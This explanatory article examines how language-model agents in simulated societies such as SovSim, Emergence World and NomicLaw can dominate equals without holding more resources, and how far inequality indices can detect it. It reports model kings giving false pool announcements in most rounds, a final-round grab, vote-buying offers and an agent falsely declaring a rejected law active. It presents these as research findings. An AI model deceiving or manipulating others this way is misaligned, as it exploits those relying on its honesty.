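# Dominance without unequal resources in societies of language-model agents

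## What equality of resources measures and what dominance means

A language-model society is a simulation in which several agents act repeatedly in a shared environment, and a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) chooses each agent's actions. Researchers use these societies to study cooperation, trade and how social norms emerge. Many researchers also track inequality of money or other resources. A widening gap is one sign that an agent is gaining control over the others.

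One agent can control others without having more resources than they do. Suppose five agents hold 20 units of money each, and the rules let the first agent alone decide every question, including who does which job, who may trade with whom and how the group spends its earnings. If the first agent never takes extra money for itself, all five remain equal in money, although four of them have no say in anything. This example is artificial, but simulations have come close to it through means such as rules, voting procedures, delegated authority, alliances and private information.

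### How the simulations work

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, describes SovSim, a simple society of four language-model agents that draw on a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. The pool starts at $120. All four agents run on the same model and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before anything else. This prompt assigns the agent a role, such as citizen or king, and explains the rules of the pool, the payoff formula and the order of moves. Each round, a second prompt gives the current size of the pool, the number of rounds remaining and a short summary of earlier rounds, which serves as the agent's memory. The agent reasons in text and chooses how much to take. The program then subtracts the amounts taken, doubles the remainder up to a ceiling of $120, and starts the next round. If less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently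 gone.

Other simulated societies are more complex. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) places 100 agents in a copy of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 19 possible actions, from buying food to searching one's own memory. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates five agents that recommend actions to one another before each of them chooses, and every prompt contains the agent's last ten rounds. The effect of memory seems to depend on the setting. When Hansen and colleagues removed it, the share of hard jobs among those that competing agents attempted rose from 38.1% to 56.6%. Regmi and colleagues detected no change in any outcome when they deleted their agents' memory, but switching the underlying model changed every outcome.

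Some researchers would not call any of these systems a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes studying agent societies in their own right rather than as stand-ins for human ones, sets four conditions: each agent has its own objective, common rules bind all the agents, the agents decide for themselves, and the population is large and interacts for long enough to produce patterns that no individual agent explains. Lee, Bu and colleagues think no existing system meets all four. SovSim, with four agents, is plainly too small. Using the word more loosely does little harm to the study of dominance, which requires only a few agents and a relation that lasts more than one round, but it leaves open whether anything found among four agents would hold among thousands.

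The resource differs between simulations. In the Energy Society it is energy, which agents spend to generate text and earn by answering exam questions. In the Pokhara town it is the money in an agent's wallet and bank account. An agent's holdings are the countable resources it has at a given time, but the researcher's choice of what to count leaves some things out. The town's businesses keep their cash in separate accounts, so an owner who sets prices and pays wages can control more money than its personal balance.

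### The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index

Two numbers do most of the work of summarising holdings. The Gini coefficient measures inequality through the gaps between pairs. In the form that the reference site MathWorld gives, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where xᵢ is what agent i holds, n is the number of agents and μ is their average holding. When five agents hold 20 units each, every gap is zero and so is G. Now divide the same 100 units as 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10. The rich agent differs from each of the four others by 50, and the double sum counts each pair twice, which makes 400. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 20, or 1,000. G is therefore 0.4.

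The Herfindahl index measures concentration. It adds up the squares of the agents' shares:

H = Σᵢ sᵢ²

The squares of five equal shares of 0.2 sum to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. In the unequal division, the rich agent contributes 0.36 and each of the other four contributes 0.01, for a total of 0.4. The two indices agree here only by coincidence.

| Holdings of five agents | Gini coefficient | Gini × n/(n−1) | Herfindahl index |
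|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Both scales give odd values in small groups. When one agent has everything, the Gini coefficient is only (n−1)/n, which is 0.8 for five agents, and it approaches 1 only as the population grows. The economist Oded Stark treats this as a difficulty, since a measure that runs from 0 to 1 should equal 1 under perfect inequality. Multiplying the coefficient by n/(n−1) is one remedy, and *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of a growing city, does this in its measure of equality. The correction raises the coefficient by about 1% for a hundred agents and by a third for four.

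The Herfindahl index has the opposite problem, because its minimum of 1/n is high when n is small. Competition authorities calculate the index from percentages instead of fractions, so a monopoly scores 10,000 points. In an example on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent score 2,600, only slightly above the 2,500 that four identical firms would score. The department's *Guideline 1* on mergers classifies a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated, but five agents with equal resources would score 2,000. Thresholds for industries are therefore useless in a small society, where the sensible comparison is with 1/n.

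A Gini coefficient depends on which quantity is measured and on who counts as one agent. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) audits AITRAP, a platform created by the paper's first author, on which 22 agents earn credits by adding pieces of reasoning to a shared network. On October 22 the Gini coefficient was 0.582 for the agents' activity scores and 0.745 for the number of pieces each had contributed. The 95% intervals overlap considerably (0.41 to 0.72, and 0.57 to 0.84), so the size of the difference is uncertain, but Lei and Lei plausibly attribute it to taxes and refunds, which even out the scores without changing the counts. Three days later the coefficient for scores was 0.577, or 0.625 if seats that seemed to belong to the same entity were counted as one.

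Market research uses the word "dominance" differently. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) applies the Herfindahl index to agents' market shares and also measures market dominance as the amount by which the top agent's share exceeds a target share. If the target is an equal split, the five agents with 20 units each would score zero on market dominance. Both indices and this third measure take only a list of amounts as input, so they don't account for who makes the decisions.

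### Dominance and leverage

In the sense that fits the five-agent case, dominance is a lasting state in which one agent's choices affect the others' outcomes far more than their choices affect its own. Leverage is anything an agent could use to change what others do or get, whether or not the agent has used it. Examples include the right to set wages, a secret, and an ally with a vote.

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the idea behind these definitions its standard form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of ranking people from most to least powerful. Someone may dominate one person and give way to another, so the statement that X has power is empty until it specifies over whom. Power is "a property of the social relation", and it rests on dependence. A depends on B more heavily the more A wants something that B can grant or refuse, and less heavily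 the easier it is for A to get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson then sets the power of A over B equal to the dependence of B on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The same equation with A and B swapped gives B's power over A. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A, so two agents may have great power over each other without either having an advantage. Dominance requires a large, lasting advantage over the others. Wealth has no special place in the theory, because a possession that brings power in one relation may bring none in another.

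The Energy Society shows how dependence can change without any transfer of wealth to the powerful party. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down, and only a donation from another agent can revive it. It depends little on any one of four possible donors, but if only one other agent is still running, it depends on that agent completely, even if that agent has barely enough energy to spare.

Position in a network can have the same effect. *A theory on power in networks* (Bozzo and Franceschet, 2018) considers three actors in a line, A–B–C, each of whom can deal with only one neighbour at a time. B can choose between A and C, who can deal only with B. Giving all three 20 units leaves B's position as strong as before. Adding a fourth actor, D, on the far side of C weakens B because C now has an alternative, even though B's resources and direct connections are unchanged.

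The requirement that dominance last also has a precedent in *The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959), which limits power to more or less enduring relations and excludes influence too brief or changeable to predict from the relationship. An agent that happens to cast the deciding vote once in 30 rounds is not dominant. How long dominance must last is a matter of judgement, but a fair minimum would be several rounds in which the other agents had a chance to respond.

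Scholars have long disagreed about whether power is a capacity or the use of that capacity. According to the encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power*, Max Weber used the term for the capacity, while Robert Dahl and Herbert Simon used it for actual use. The choice of definition matters because simulated agents leave a lot of leverage unused. Owners in the Pokhara town could change their prices at any time, yet agents called the price-setting tool about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls per run, and only 0.3% of menu items ever changed price. Hansen and colleagues added an easy act of sabotage that cancelled the reward for a job, whoever did it. Only one agent used it, four times across all runs.

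Capacity is a better guide to dominance than conduct, as SovSim illustrates. The king in that simulation moves last and may take everything that remains in the pool. In the surviving runs that Borah charts for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. The rule that allowed this had been in force since the first round, but a record of what the king took would have shown little sign of dominance until the game was almost over.

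Measures of power use are easier to compute, but they can misrepresent how much power an agent has. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) has 18 agents propose to one another how to divide their labour, and scores an agent's "decision authority" by how closely the others' final choices match its proposals. An agent that makes no proposals scores zero, whatever it could have obtained by asking. An agent can also score high by guessing what the others were going to do anyway and proposing it. Emerson anticipated this second problem by pointing out that power becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do.

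Dominance is also different from harm. The GPT-4o king could have emptied the pool in any round, but the pool lasted all 12 rounds in each of five runs, and the group's total payoff averaged 953, compared with 1,052 for four equal citizens. Borah also tested a weaker ruler, a boss, who moves last but has the same limit on taking as everyone else. Under a GPT-4o boss the total was 1,083, no worse than among equals. A GPT-4o-mini king played under the same rules as the GPT-4o king and was equally dominant, but the pool lasted only one round. A king can empty the pool in one move, while a lone peasant can take at most 30 of the 120 dollars, and the remaining 90 grows back to 120 by the next round if nobody else takes anything. The peasants under GPT-4o did well because their king limited what it took, which they could not have forced it to do.

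### Three meanings of equal resources

"Equal resources" can mean that agents start with the same endowment, have the same holdings while the simulation runs, or end with the same payoff, which is what an agent has gained over a round or a whole run. Agents that are equal in one of these senses are often unequal in another.

Equal endowments are the easiest kind of equality to arrange, but not every simulation has them. The 20 agents in *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), a study of how opinions form in a simulated economy, each start with a random amount of cash between 0 and 100. A uniform draw over that range has a Gini coefficient of about one third before any agent acts. If one of those agents later came to control the others, its starting cash would be an obvious rival explanation. SovSim avoids this problem because its agents have no private funds and the pool belongs to all of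 them.

Agents' holdings are harder to keep equal. In the Energy Society, the energy deducted for each token generated (a word or piece of a word) rises with the square root of the model's size, so a model with nine billion parameters loses one and a half times as much per token as one with four billion. The larger model also writes more. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three small models stayed active for all 30 rounds, while the largest ran out of energy after 5.2 rounds on average.

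Measured equality also depends on when holdings are measured. Regmi and colleagues ran most of their simulations for two simulated weeks, and agents' final wealth rankings were almost the same as their first (a rank correlation of 0.964). In one run that continued for 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.752 and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to about 0.643, with most of the change over by week ten. Even this single run shows that a claim about equal holdings should specify when they were measured. It should also specify whether it concerns a stock, such as wealth, or a flow, such as income, because agents with equal incomes can still hold very unequal wealth. *SimCity* records a separate Gini coefficient for each.

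SovSim comes closest to the opening case in its payoffs. Borah measures payoff equality as one minus the Gini coefficient of total payoffs, so 1 means all agents gained the same. Equality was nearly perfect among four citizens. Averaged over the models, it fell by 4.3% with a boss, by 14.6% with a king, and by 28.6% with a king who could also misreport the size of the pool. The boss was a privileged last mover, yet payoffs in its group stayed almost equal. Results varied widely between models. With Grok-4.1 in the misreporting game, equality fell by 75%, about the largest fall possible with four agents, which means that one of them collected practically everything.

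Few simulations keep endowments, holdings and payoffs all equal. SovSim starts its agents as equals but lets their payoffs diverge, and the Pokhara town was unequal from the start. Anyone presenting evidence that an agent can dominate its equals therefore has to say which of the three were equal, and how nearly.

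## Rules that give one agent the last move or the right to make laws

The simplest way to make one agent dominant is to write its advantage into the rules. SovSim's agents are otherwise alike, and Borah varies the order of moves, how much the last mover may take, and what the others know about the pool. This makes SovSim a fairly clean test of whether a measure of equality detects a privileged position. In other simulations the agents write rules themselves, so an agent must win votes for any rule that would give it an advantage.

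### A round of the common-pool game

In SovSim's shared pool of $120, which doubles after each round up to that maximum and collapses below $12, an ordinary agent may take up to $30 per round, in multiples of $3. Its payoff for the round is

πᵢ = zᵢ/3 + R/4

where zᵢ is the amount that agent i took and R is the amount left after everyone has taken. The first term is private, while the second is the same for all four agents.

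If each of the four agents takes $15, $60 remains, each agent earns 5 + 15 = 20, and the pool doubles back to $120. They can repeat this every round. If one agent takes $30 while the others still take $15, it earns 21.25, the others earn 16.25, and the next round starts with only $90. Each extra $3 an agent takes adds 1 to its private term and removes 0.75 from everyone's shared term, so the taker gains 0.25 and each of the others loses 0.75, before counting the damage to later rounds.

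Borah runs this game under four sets of rules. In the baseline, four citizens have the same rights and choose simultaneously. In two other versions, a boss with three workers or a king with three peasants moves last, after seeing what each of the others took. The boss is still bound by the $30 limit, but the king has no limit. In the final version, the king also learns the true size of the pool before anyone moves and announces a figure to the peasants. They know the announcement may be false but don't see the true figure.

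Any agent can hurt the others by taking more, but the rules determine how much. A peasant that takes its full $30 costs each of the others 7.5 in that round. If the peasants leave $84, a king that takes it all gains 7 compared with taking nothing, costs each peasant 21, and ends the game.

### Equality and survival under a king

Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models. The table gives the results for the king game without announcements. A run survives if the pool lasts all 12 rounds, and the payoffs are group totals averaged over the runs.

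| Model | Payoff equality | Runs that survived | Average rounds survived | Group payoff with a king | Group payoff among citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.975 | 60% | 11.4 | 784 | 931 |
| o3 | 0.966 | 40% | 7.2 | 551 | 929 |
| Grok-4.1 | 0.962 | 0% | 2.0 | 118 | 920 |
| GPT-4o | 0.960 | 100% | 12.0 | 953 | 1,052 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.960 | 100% | 12.0 | 916 | 920 |
| GPT-5 | 0.952 | 0% | 3.8 | 185 | 925 |
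| o4-mini | 0.930 | 0% | 1.2 | 54 | 611 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.855 | 0% | 2.0 | 62 | 920 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.665 | 0% | 1.0 | 40 | 901 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.653 | 0% | 1.0 | 42 | 1,032 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.475 | 0% | 1.0 | 40 | 694 |

Payoff equality barely differs among the first six models, but their outcomes range from complete success to collapse after two rounds. Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.960 for equality and kept the pool alive in every run. Grok-4.1 scored 0.962, but its agents earned about an eighth of what they had earned as citizens. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4o scored 0.960 and all five of its runs survived, o3 scored 0.966 and two of five survived, and GPT-5 scored 0.952 and none of its five survived.

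When the pool survives, the shared term reduces the king's relative advantage. Suppose each peasant takes $12 per round and the king takes $24. The remaining $60 adds 15 to everyone's payoff, so each peasant earns 19 and the king earns 23. Payoff equality is 0.963, although the king takes twice as much as anyone else. If the private term were the whole payoff, equality would be only 0.85.

The king's right to take everything can make the pool collapse while payoffs stay equal, because the peasants take as much as they can before the king moves. Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the maximum themselves. If each of the three peasants takes $30, the king can take only the last $30, and everyone earns 10. Payoff equality is then a perfect 1, but the pool is gone after one round.

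The equality index can even be higher when the pool collapses than when it survives. With GPT-5 agents under a boss, the pool survived every run and the group earned 942. The boss routinely took its full $30 while the workers took around $9 each, which put equality at 0.938. With GPT-5 agents under a king, the pool never survived and the group earned 185, but equality was slightly higher, at 0.952.

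Payoff equality does fall when the peasants hold back and the king does not. In one GPT-4o-mini run, the peasants left $78 in the first round and the king took $72 of it, leaving $6, which was too little for the pool to recover. The king earned 25.5 and the peasants about 6 each. The Gemma figures are consistent with peasants who took $9 each and a king who took the remaining $93. In these data, all four models with equality below 0.9 lost the pool within two rounds, but high equality did not indicate that the pool would survive.

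### What the limit on the last mover changes

Comparing the boss with the king separates the effect of moving last from the effect of having the right to take everything. The pool lasted an average of 11.5 rounds among citizens, 8.2 under a boss and 4.5 under a king across the six models that Borah analyses in most detail. When Borah matched the boss and king runs in 30 pairs, the pool lasted longer under the boss in 22, equally long in seven and less long in one. The $30 limit removed only the last mover's most destructive options and left its information and place in the order unchanged.

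Giving one agent the last move was still harmful with some models. Four GPT-4o-mini citizens always completed the 12 rounds, but with a boss their pool lasted 4.4 rounds on average. In the first round, one GPT-4o-mini boss calculated that taking $30 would pay it 20.5 and taking $27 would pay it 20.25, and chose $30. It also calculated what the pool would be worth afterwards but gave that no weight.

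Weak arithmetic does not explain such collapses. Borah asked each of six models 50 questions about how much an agent could take without shrinking the pool. GPT-4o-mini answered all of them correctly, yet when it played the king, it emptied the pool in the first round of every run. Across all eleven models, the larger the share of the remaining pool the last mover took, the fewer rounds the run lasted (r = −0.86). Part of this correlation follows from the rules, because taking everything ends the game, so the figure is weaker evidence about the models' motives than it might seem.

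### The final round and the false announcements

The GPT-4o king abruptly raised its take from about $15 in round 11 to about $75 in round 12. In round 11, it wrote that the pool needed to stay high for the last month. In round 12, it wrote that no future months remained to protect, and it set out to maximise its own payoff.

Adding up payoffs over the whole game largely hides this change. Suppose the peasants take $12 each in every round, while the king takes $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and $72 in the twelfth. Payoff equality within each round is 0.99 through round 11 and drops to 0.69 in round 12. Equality of total payoffs is still 0.98 at the end, because eleven nearly equal rounds outweigh one very unequal one. A per-round index would show the change, but only after the king had taken the money.

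Once the king could announce the size of the pool, it usually gave a false figure. Across six models, the announcement was wrong in 108 of 115 rounds, or 93.9%. GPT-4o and o3 account for 83 of those rounds because their pools lasted longest, so the percentage mostly reflects these two models. The o4-mini king announced the true size in three of its six rounds.

Kings running on five of the six models tended to announce a smaller pool than there was, which encourages peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. The GPT-4o-mini king announced too large a pool. The average error in the false announcements ranged from $17 for GPT-4o to $120 for o4-mini, so the o4-mini king must have announced that the pool was empty when it was full.

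This extra power affected how the agents divided the money more than how long the pool lasted. The pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average instead of 4.5, a difference that Borah could not distinguish from chance. Average payoff equality fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the king's share of what the peasants left rose by about nine percentage points. The index therefore reflected an abuse of power on average, but it would not have revealed the deception by the o3 king, which gave false figures in 39 of 43 rounds, with an average error of $44, while payoff equality stayed at 0.953. In one first round, this king misled the peasants about the one fact they needed, announcing $80 when the pool held $120, and then took nothing.

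### Role names, human kings and the limits of the evidence

A model told it is a king might act like a king in a story. To check this, Borah reran the king game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under neutral names, "Agent D" for the king and "Agent A" for a peasant. The results hardly changed. GPT-4o's pool again survived all five runs, and the last mover took 30.0% of what was left, compared with 29.7% under the original names. GPT-4o-mini's pool again collapsed almost immediately in all five. For these two models, the rules seem to matter much more than the title. Borah did not repeat the test with the other nine models.

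SovSim adapts a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker published in 2011. According to Borah, 280 people played in 70 groups of four, and each group played only once. Human kings took $18.16 on average from the common pool. In another version with equivalent payoffs, each player started with $30 of private money and chose how much to put into a group fund. The kings in that version took only $0.63. People were evidently far more willing to take from a common pool than to take what others had contributed.

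Borah compares human kings, who played only once, with the models' kings in the first of 12 rounds. GPT-4o's king took $17.40 on average, o3's $12.60 and GPT-5's $25.80, while Llama-3.3-70B's took $60 and GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. Borah concludes that GPT-4o behaves most like a human king, but the models' kings had a selfish reason to hold back in the first round that the human kings lacked, since they had later rounds to protect. The final round is the closer comparison because no rounds follow it, and there the GPT-4o king took about four times as much as the average human king.

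Borah reports that human peasants left $13.41 in the pool when the king moved, but the kings could not have taken an average of $18.16 from that. The number makes sense if it is the part of the $30 limit that each peasant left untouched. Human peasants would then have taken about $16.59 each, and GPT-4o's peasants $12.

Five runs per condition is a small sample, and these runs contain less information than five varied ones would because Borah set the models' randomness to zero for the main results. All five Gemini-3.1-Flash runs under a king, for example, produced the same group payoff to the nearest dollar. When Borah raised the randomness for GPT-4o, one king run in five collapsed at each of the two highest settings. The society also has only four agents, who cannot talk to one another, punish anyone or form a coalition, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The survival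 rates are therefore a poor guide to how current systems would behave. But payoff equality would be a weak signal with any model whose agents made the same choices, because that weakness follows from the payoff formula.

### Laws that agents write

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose residents can change its rules, whereas SovSim's peasants cannot change the rules that put them at the king's mercy. Ten agents live in the town for 15 days, with more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools, which range from sending a message to setting fire to a building. They need a currency called ComputeCredits to recharge their energy, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. To earn credits, agents present their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Akkil and colleagues ran the same town with each of four models separately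 and also with a mixture of all four.

Any agent can propose a law at the town hall. A proposal passes with the support of 70% of all agents. The proposer's own support counts automatically, so a proposer in a town of ten needs six others. A language-model administrator then puts the decision into effect. It can amend the constitution, register a new tool, or create or remove an agent, so a law can determine whether another agent survives.

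On the first day in the town run entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent called Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" that would redistribute credits from stagnant agents. Six others voted for it and the administrator implemented it. Flora's role was "resource strategist", and its instructions told it to push for taxes, bounties and penalties, to lobby agents before votes, and to use resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". The episode shows that an agent with such instructions can turn them into law within a day, but not that an agent would seek power unprompted.

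Whether the tax gave Flora any lasting advantage depends on its terms. If it applied to every agent under a fixed test of inactivity, it would bind Flora too. If Flora could decide who counted as inactive, or exempt agents in return for favours or information about the others, it would have leverage over every agent that might owe the tax, even if it never collected a credit for itself. Akkil and colleagues give the title, the votes and the outcome, but neither they nor *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's blog post about the study, reports any such discretion or offer of an exemption. The tax is therefore a documented case of an agent making law, but not of dominance.

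The 70% rule would make such a privilege hard to remove. In a group of ten agents, repealing it would take seven votes, as granting it did, so the privileged agent and three allies could block repeal indefinitely.

Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI describes this as a rubber-stamp dynamic, with almost no meaningful dissent. The percentage may exaggerate the agreement, though, because a proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the author's. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal suggests that voting often stopped there, before the remaining three agents had voted. If a town approves everyone's proposals, no single author has an edge. The published indicators count proposals and votes by town, not by author, so they cannot show whether a few agents wrote most of the laws.

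Agents also tried to get their way by less formal means. In the town run by Grok 4.1 Fast, Akkil and colleagues counted about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. They checked such offers against the records of votes and payments in all five towns and could confirm only two completed deals. In one, two agents exchanged votes without payment, and in the other, the agent who received credits refunded them and publicly rejected the deal. Flora, this time running on Gemini in the mixed town, announced that a constitutional article was active although the agents had rejected it. Such a claim might get others to obey a law that never passed, but Akkil and colleagues don't report whether anyone did.

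Every agent in these towns started with three credits, so the Gini coefficient was zero. By the end, the coefficient had risen to 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 in the mixed town. All the agents in the other two towns had died. Akkil and colleagues calculated the coefficient only at the end, so it doesn't show how unequal holdings were when the agents adopted each law. Holdings were probably still fairly equal when Flora's tax passed on the first day.

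The coefficient of 0.59 for the mixed town covers only the three agents still alive. The highest possible coefficient for three agents is 0.67, so the richest of them held about nine tenths of all the credits. Akkil and colleagues treat a coefficient above 0.60 as a sign of substantial concentration, so the town fell just below their threshold even though one agent owned nearly everything. An observer who tracked only wealth would have had good reason to worry about the mixed town if they had corrected for the number of survivors.

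These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs followed a similar general course but produced different numbers. They also caution that with so few agents, a change in one agent's wealth can move the coefficient considerably. None of the three surviving towns had both lasting equality of holdings and one agent shown to control the others.

### Whether one lawmaker keeps winning

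*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) describes a simulation that links every proposed law to its author and result, so an agent that keeps making the laws would be easier to spot. The simulation is inspired by Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move. Each game presents the agents with a legal dilemma about AI and lasts five rounds. In every round, each agent proposes a law, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns its author 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earns 5. All the agents see earlier proposals, votes and scores.

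In the main experiment, ten agents, each running on a different open model, played 24 games with 120 rounds in total. Thirty rounds had no winner. Of the other 90, DeepSeek-R1 won 21, Llama2 won 16 and Phi4-Reasoning won 13, while Gemma3 and Llama3 won one each. If all ten had been equally persuasive, each would have won about nine, and Hota and Jokinen put the probability of a result this uneven at about three in ten million. The true probability is probably higher, because their test treats the rounds as independent, although rounds in the same game share a dilemma and the agents' memories. Even so, the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the models with the fewest wins is too large to dismiss.

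The agents had identical rights, yet the Gini coefficient of their ten win counts was 0.41. This unequal record does not amount to dominance. DeepSeek-R1 had 21 wins over 24 games, less than one per five-round game, and other agents won more than three quarters of the decided rounds. Hota and Jokinen also erased the agents' memories between games, so no agent could carry over a reputation or a debt of gratitude. The wins probably reflect how well each model writes and argues for proposals, more than any position an agent built up.

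In the mixed groups, agents changed their vote between consecutive rounds of a game 72% of the time, too often to suggest a loyal following. Hota and Jokinen also found that the first-round proposer's rule prevailed 12% of the time in the mixed groups and 25% in groups of five copies of the same model. They attribute the difference to the diversity of the models. Group size is a simpler explanation, because a randomly chosen agent would win about 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five.

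A winning law in NomicLaw adds to its author's score but doesn't change the voting procedure or how points are awarded, so DeepSeek-R1 could not use one victory to make the next more likely. Every agent's proposal reaches the ballot in every round, and no agent can prevent this.

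## Control of the agenda and the power to veto

Many groups, unlike those in NomicLaw, have an agenda setter, a member who chooses which proposals the others vote on or in what order. An agenda setter can have only one vote and no more money than anyone else and still decide most questions. A veto, which lets one agent block a decision the others support, is more limited because its holder can stop a proposal but may be unable to put a better one to a vote.

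### The order of the votes

Suppose three agents hold 20 units each and must choose one of three projects, which they rank differently.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by two votes to one, since A and C prefer it. Y beats Z with the votes of A and B, and Z beats X with the votes of B and C. No project beats both of the others, so the result depends on which two the group compares first.

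If the winner of the first vote faces the remaining project, and everyone votes for the project they prefer, the project that enters last always wins. When A sets the order, it puts Y against Z first. Y wins, then loses to X, A's favourite. B could get Y by starting with X against Z, and C could get Z by starting with X against Y.

Agents that think ahead can defeat A's order. B and C can foresee that Y would lose to X in the second vote, so choosing Y in the first vote would give them X. Both prefer Z to X, so they vote for Z, which then beats X. But A can respond by putting X against Z first and leaving Y for the second vote. Z would lose to Y in that vote, whereas X would win. C prefers X to Y, so it votes for X in the first vote even though Z is its favourite, and A gets X. Whoever sets the order can therefore get its favourite from both short-sighted and far-sighted voters, provided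 it knows which kind it faces.

The choice of project need not change anyone's holdings. Even if it does, inequality after one decision does not show who set the order. Suppose each agent earns 3 points when the group picks its first choice, 2 for its second and 1 for its third. The Gini coefficient of these payoffs is 0.22 whichever project wins. Only totals over many rounds distinguish a group in which one agent always sets the order from one in which agents take turns. If A sets the order for 30 rounds, the totals are 90, 30 and 60, and the coefficient is still 0.22. If the agents take turns, everyone ends with 60 and the coefficient is zero.

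With more options, an agenda setter can lead a group to a policy that every voter likes less than the original one. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four policies, where z is initially in force. The setter ranks them w > x > y > z, from best to worst. The three voters rank them z > w > x > y, x > y > z > w, and y > z > w > x. All three voters prefer z to w, but the setter still gets w in three rounds by proposing y, then x, then w, each against the policy then in force.

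The voters look ahead when they accept these proposals. In the last round, w beats x with the votes of the first and third voters. In the second round, these two know that accepting x will lead to w, while rejecting it will keep y in force and let the setter propose x again at the end. Both prefer w to x, so they accept. In the first round, accepting y leads to w. Rejecting it would keep z only for that round, because the setter would still have time to move the group to y and then to x. The same two voters therefore accept y.

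Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a setter can lead short-sighted voters to almost any outcome. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found in 1984 that far-sighted voters limit what a setter can achieve, but their setter had to announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance. In the example above, such a setter could get only x. When Ali, Bernheim and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, far-sighted voters lost most of this protection.

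Their theorem has two important conditions. The first is a deadline, since earlier work found that open-ended negotiation severely limits the setter. Simulations often have one, as SovSim does. The second is that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This holds under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, as long as side payments are possible. In equilibrium the setter pays no one, so a record of transfers would contain no bribes.

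### A single take-it-or-leave-it proposal

An agenda setter can have great influence with just one proposal. The standard model is from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). Suppose a society must decide how many hours a week every agent works on a common project. The current figure is 0, the decisive voter wants 4, and the setter wants 10. The rule applies equally to every agent, so it need not make any agent richer than another.

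The voter compares the proposal with the status quo of zero hours. Its ideal is 4 hours, so 0 and 8 are equally far from what it wants. It will therefore accept anything up to 8, and the setter proposes 8, or slightly less so that the voter strictly prefers the proposal. If the voter had the right to propose, it would choose 4, and the setter would accept because it prefers 4 to 0. Giving that right to the setter instead moves the outcome from 4 to 8 and leaves the voter no better off than under the status quo.

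The setter can then hold the rule at 8 by doing nothing. The voter would like to return to 4, but only the setter can put that to a vote. A record of the following rounds would contain no proposals or votes, even though the setter was preventing a change.

The setter's advantage depends on how bad the status quo is for the voter. If the rule had started at 3 hours, the voter would have accepted no more than 5. A change in Oregon's school budget rules came close to testing this. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to a very low level of spending, or to none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter?* that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Improving the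 fallback for voters in a simulated society should weaken an agenda setter in the same way, even if the setter keeps its right to propose.

The setter also has to know what the voter wants. If it believes the voter's ideal is 4 when it is really 3, its proposal of 8 fails and the status quo remains. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer that is unsure what the veto holder wants and can offer a menu instead of a single option. Under some conditions, its best strategy is to let the veto holder choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, so the veto holder often gets exactly what it wants. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that a proposer may recover some of this lost power if it can influence what the veto holder believes about its own interests.

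Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Its predictions require knowing the setter's and voters' preferences, the rules, what information each side has, and whether voters look ahead. A simulation's designer can specify most of this, which makes the model easier to apply there than in a legislature, but finding out how the language models will vote takes an experiment.

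### How much voting power a veto gives

A power index, computed from the voting rules, measures how often an agent is pivotal, meaning that its vote turns a losing group into a winning one. *Voting Power* (Das and Rezek, 2018) describes the two most widely used indices. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced one in 1954, and John Banzhaf popularised the other in 1965.

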